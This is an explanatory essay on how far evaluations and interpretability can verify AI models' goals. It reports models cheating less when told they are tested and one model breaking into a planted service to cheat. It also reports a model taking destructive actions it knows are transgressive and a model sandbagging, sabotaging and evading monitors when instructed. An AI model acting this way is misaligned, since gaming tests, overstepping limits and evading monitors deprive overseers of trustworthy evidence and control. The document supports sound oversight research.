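In the OpenAI study, all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in comparable real work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. How a model interpreted the test seemed to matter more than whether it recognized that it was being tested. In attempts where a model correctly identified the test as one about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. Where it identified the test as one about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its materials, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it treated the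 warning itself as the attack. The test and real cases were only approximately matched, and six models is a small sample.

Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, seems to react in the more worrying direction, cheating less when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added one line to a prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57% to 53%). The result comes from a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The method is attractive because it needs no access to the weights and changes only one thing. It is harder to run in reverse, because telling a model that nobody is testing it may well lead it to infer that it is being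 tested.

OpenAI tried to get around the problem by replaying real work. It took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra produce a new ending while another model simulated the tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. When a judge model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. The simulations were therefore fairly realistic, although the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra may be better at noticing a fake. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is decent evidence that Astra behaves better than its predecessor at ordinary programming, but much weaker evidence about situations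 that seldom arise in that work.

Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because Astra was so often aware of being tested and Apollo had so little time. A well-behaved model and a badly motivated one that recognises tests would both pass, so the likelihood ratio between these two accounts is close to 1.

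### Why proofs get expensive

A proof about the weights would cover inputs that nobody has tried, which testing can't do. Such proofs rely on an explanation of the network, as the proofs for networks that combine permutations did. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a better explanation gives a tighter bound on performance and a shorter proof.

Without an explanation of how a model works, the only general way to prove a claim about its behavior is to run it on every input. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of just ten tokens. A usable proof therefore has to treat huge numbers of inputs alike, which it can do only where they are alike according to the explanation.

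Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers that find the largest number in a list. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), they identify the main obstacle as "compounding structureless errors". An explanation never matches the weights perfectly. Each matrix leaves a remainder with no pattern that could be used in a proof, so the proof has to allow for the largest error that a remainder of that size could cause. Later layers can then amplify that error. If each layer could at worst double the error it receives, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to 0.16 after four layers and to more than 10 after ten. In practice most such errors would partly cancel, but a proof can't rely on that.

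Their transformers had a single layer and no MLPs. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates for typical cases. That might make larger models tractable, but it would give up much of what makes a proof attractive for questions about goals, where people worry about untypical cases. A more basic difficulty is that nobody has written a condition for "does not want to deceive its developers" that a program can check, as it can check "outputs the largest number".

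### Taking weights apart without a proof

Parameter decomposition asks for less. It tries to split a model's weights into simple pieces that researchers can interpret one at a time. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix approximately as a sum

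W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

in which each piece reads one direction, v, from the incoming activations and writes along another, u. A second network predicts which pieces matter for each input, and training pushes that number down. The method then searches for the most damaging way to remove the pieces that supposedly don't matter, in whole or in part, and penalises any change in the model's output.

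That search is meant to exclude fake explanations. Somebody could invent one piece for each text in the training data, built to reproduce the model's output on that text and ignored everywhere else. Like a lookup table, this would match every output without explaining how the model produces it. But the pieces for two texts interfere with each other when both are left in, so the fake fails when the method removes other combinations of pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that surviving such removals allows explanations of single inputs to add up to an explanation of the model.

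Their decomposition holds up only against a limited search for damaging combinations of pieces to remove. The divergence between the original and altered outputs was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40.2 after 320 steps, so removing some sets of supposedly unimportant pieces changes the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that complete robustness is necessary or even desirable, since an extensive search can exploit noise that would never matter in practice.

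That seems right for most purposes. But a mechanism that operates only in rare situations is also unimportant on nearly every input, and someone checking a model's goals would want to find that kind of mechanism.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied the approach to Qwen-3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, about 120 times as many as the earlier model. They took apart only part of Qwen-3-8B, and their main comparison used one weight matrix from each of three models. They tied each piece of the matrix to a feature in the model's activations and trained the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output rather than the model's final output.

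Cao and colleagues tested whether their pieces made sense by showing a language model four texts that activated one piece and one text that activated a different piece, and asking it to find the odd one out. On a matrix from Gemma 2 2B, it was right 62% of the time with their pieces. With pieces from Bushnaq and colleagues' method it was right 20% of the time, which is no better than guessing, so that method evidently did not work on this larger model. Cao and colleagues left out the search for damaging removals, which had mixed or negative effects in their trials. Their pieces are therefore easier to read, but it is less clear that explanations built from them would account for what the model does. The odd-one-out test does not measure this, because a piece can respond to a recognisable kind of text without doing what a researcher supposes.

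The largest language model that either team decomposed in full has 67 million parameters, fewer than GPT-2 small. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest two uses that need less compute and might suit disputes about goals. A developer could decompose only the change in weights that a round of further training produced, or only the pieces that matter for one kind of data. The second would still require data in which the disputed behaviour occurs.

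### Checkpoints, training data and reruns

Developers already collect some training evidence. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a section on how internal representations changed during training, and OpenAI tracked several measures of Astra's written reasoning during reinforcement learning. One was controllability, a model's ability to shape that reasoning on request, for example to answer one question while writing about something else. Higher controllability is worse for monitoring, and Astra's rose during training, which OpenAI had not seen in earlier models.

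There is some dispute about why controllability rose. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work before writing anything. Several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because other companies might follow and extend the technique until a model's reasoning became completely opaque. OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain the change in controllability, and fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalise the written reasoning to any significant extent. It found that controllability rose together with the ability to solve problems without written reasoning but, as with induction heads, the two may have a common cause.

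The decisive experiment would be to train two models that differ only in whether they loop. Researchers ran a comparable experiment on one-billion-parameter models when they suppressed induction. Repeating a frontier model's full training to change one factor would mean paying twice for the most expensive part of its development, so a developer is more likely to compare small models or repeat only the last stage of training. Either would help, but neither would rule out an effect that appears only at full size. Outsiders can't do any of this for Astra and have to rely on OpenAI's confidence.

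How much a test result means also depends on what is known about the training data. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test in which a model could cheat on nearly impossible tasks by breaking into a planted service. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted substantial attacks in 55.4% of cases and Astra in none. Astra may have learned to respect boundaries in general. The newsletter Transformer quotes a different suspicion from Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the attack. The fall to nearly zero looked to him like "whack-a-mole", with training removing particular behaviours but leaving the drives that produced them.

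The zero would be just as likely on Greenblatt's account if OpenAI had trained on copies of this test. It is more informative if, as OpenAI says, the company did not build training environments to target the test or reproduce the incident, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. AISI's simulation supports Greenblatt's account, since Astra attacked outside targets in 12% of the runs where the instructions did not mention internet access. Both results are compatible with a model that learned a fairly broad rule with gaps. Someone who could search the training data for tasks resembling each test could judge much better how broad the rule is.

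Outside evaluators have had little of this access. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its reasoning on two of those days. It had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so the comparison in the table uses GPT-5.5. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Results from one checkpoint may not hold for another.

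Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. How much this adds depends on what the evaluators can access. An evaluator who can only run the newest model for longer would reduce Apollo's problem of time but not its problem of awareness. An evaluator with old checkpoints and a searchable copy of the training data could find out when a behaviour first appeared and what the model was learning at that point. Access to the data also greatly helped the teams that looked for a hidden objective.

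### Internal evidence in system cards

Anthropic has used interventions to check whether its models behave well only because they recognise tests. Researchers find directions in the activations that represent the idea of being tested, then subtract them while the model runs. If the good behaviour depends on that recognition, the model should then behave worse.

*Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes the model's system card, which reports modest increases in some bad behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers, and limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic says the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than it appears in tests. Anthropic's other explanation is that the model may use the same representation to recognise misuse, in which case subtracting it damages a useful ability that would also work outside tests.

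Thezvi remarks that it should not be hard to find out which reading is right. Researchers could subtract the same directions in real conversations where users attempted misuse and the model showed no sign of suspecting a test. If the first reading is right, there is little recognition to remove, so the model should refuse about as often as before. If the second is right, it should refuse less often. The researchers would also need to subtract random directions of the same size, since any large enough change to its activations might make a model more compliant. The earlier disputes over patching show why this control matters, because directions in an MLP with random weights also changed GPT-2's answers.

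Steering made Opus 4.6 write less about being tested but had much less effect on awareness that it did not write down. If a steered model still recognises the test, unchanged behaviour does not prove that recognition makes no difference.

Other cards use evidence from the model's internals to interpret its conduct. Anthropic writes that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. This counts against the explanation that the model doesn't understand what it is doing. It is less informative about the motive, because a model that cares too much about finishing the user's task and one that is indifferent to rules could both know that they were breaking one. To distinguish between these motives, a researcher would have to change the model's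 representation of transgression and see whether its actions changed, then do the same with its representation of the task.

The same distinction underlies cheema's complaint about Mythos 5.2. The score of 43% rests on a judge's opinion of whether awareness shaped a choice in each record. It doesn't measure how differently the model would have behaved without that awareness, or in which direction. Anthropic had been more specific about an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5. That model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but Anthropic reported only modest effects on behaviour so far.

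### When models write down less of their reasoning

Written reasoning has been the most useful evidence in disputes about motives, both in the shutdown experiments and in METR's investigation. It may not remain so, since OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that Astra is less likely to write down anything incriminating.

Most of the decline comes from shorter reasoning. Astra more often wrote nothing or almost nothing, and much of the gap closed when OpenAI compared passages of equal length, though it remained on some tasks. In one set of health questions, for example, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave seemingly unrelated grounds. AISI also found that, without any written reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that would take a human expert about half an hour, roughly ten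 times as long as the problems GPT-5.6 Sol could solve that way.

When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. Just learning of a monitor could lead it to shorten its reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide elaborate reasoning inside innocent text, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks it can do without much reasoning. These results concern Astra's ability and don't show that it evades monitors without being asked to. A monitor that it can evade would also be an unreliable way to check whether it does.

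OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning, and says it is investigating monitors that read activations. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher there, said that monitoring written reasoning "has no good substitute now". Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said that OpenAI would hold off on scaling if monitoring deteriorated beyond a level he did not specify. The later GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading such monitoring in some tests.

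### Can interpretability verify a goal?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the most ambitious answer in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He argued that developers train models instead of designing them, so nobody can rule out deception by reading a specification, and that a deceptive model's behaviour is poor evidence of whether it is deceptive. He compared the tool he wanted to a brain scan, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027.

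Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, disagreed in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Current methods leave part of a model's activity unexplained, so a researcher who finds no deception can't tell whether there is none or whether it lies in that part. He did not think testing behaviour was reliable either, and recommended using interpretability and behavioural tests as separate layers of defence. Later that year his team announced a turn to "pragmatic" interpretability. The team would put less effort into complete reverse engineering and more into problems where it could measure progress, starting with the simplest method that might work. For example, its study of Gemini and shutdown used no internal evidence.

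Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further in 2025 and called the search for mechanisms misguided. They argued that complex systems such as brains and the weather don't reduce to a short list of parts, and that an explanation short enough for a person to understand may have to leave out most of what a huge model does. They preferred to study representations spread across the whole network. Even Sharkey and colleagues, who are far more sympathetic to the project, wrote that it had "considerable distance to cover" before reaching most of its goals.

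The evidence from 2026 partly supports each side. Parameter decomposition has moved from toy models to a small language model, which is more progress than Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument might suggest but far less than Amodei's aim requires. The most useful internal evidence in system cards concerns broad representations, such as a model's awareness that it is being tested. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend this kind of evidence, as does Nanda's team. The decline of written reasoning strengthens Amodei's case that something else is needed, but doesn't make it more likely to arrive in time.

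Much of the disagreement arises because finding a problem is different from showing that there is none. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and she uses a method that detects nine in ten such goals and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, her estimate falls to about 1.1%. A second method that is equally good and fails independently of the first would lower it to about 0.11% if it also found nothing. This is the argument for Nanda's layers, and it depends heavily on the methods failing independently. A model that recognises tests and writes down little of its reasoning could pass a behavioural test and a reasoning monitor for the same reason, and then the second pass would hardly lower her estimate.

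Nobody knows how often audits would detect hidden goals in a real frontier model. Researchers can measure a detection rate by planting goals, but goals that arise by themselves may be harder to find. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low". That judgement rests on many kinds of evidence, and none of the methods in the card could have established it alone.
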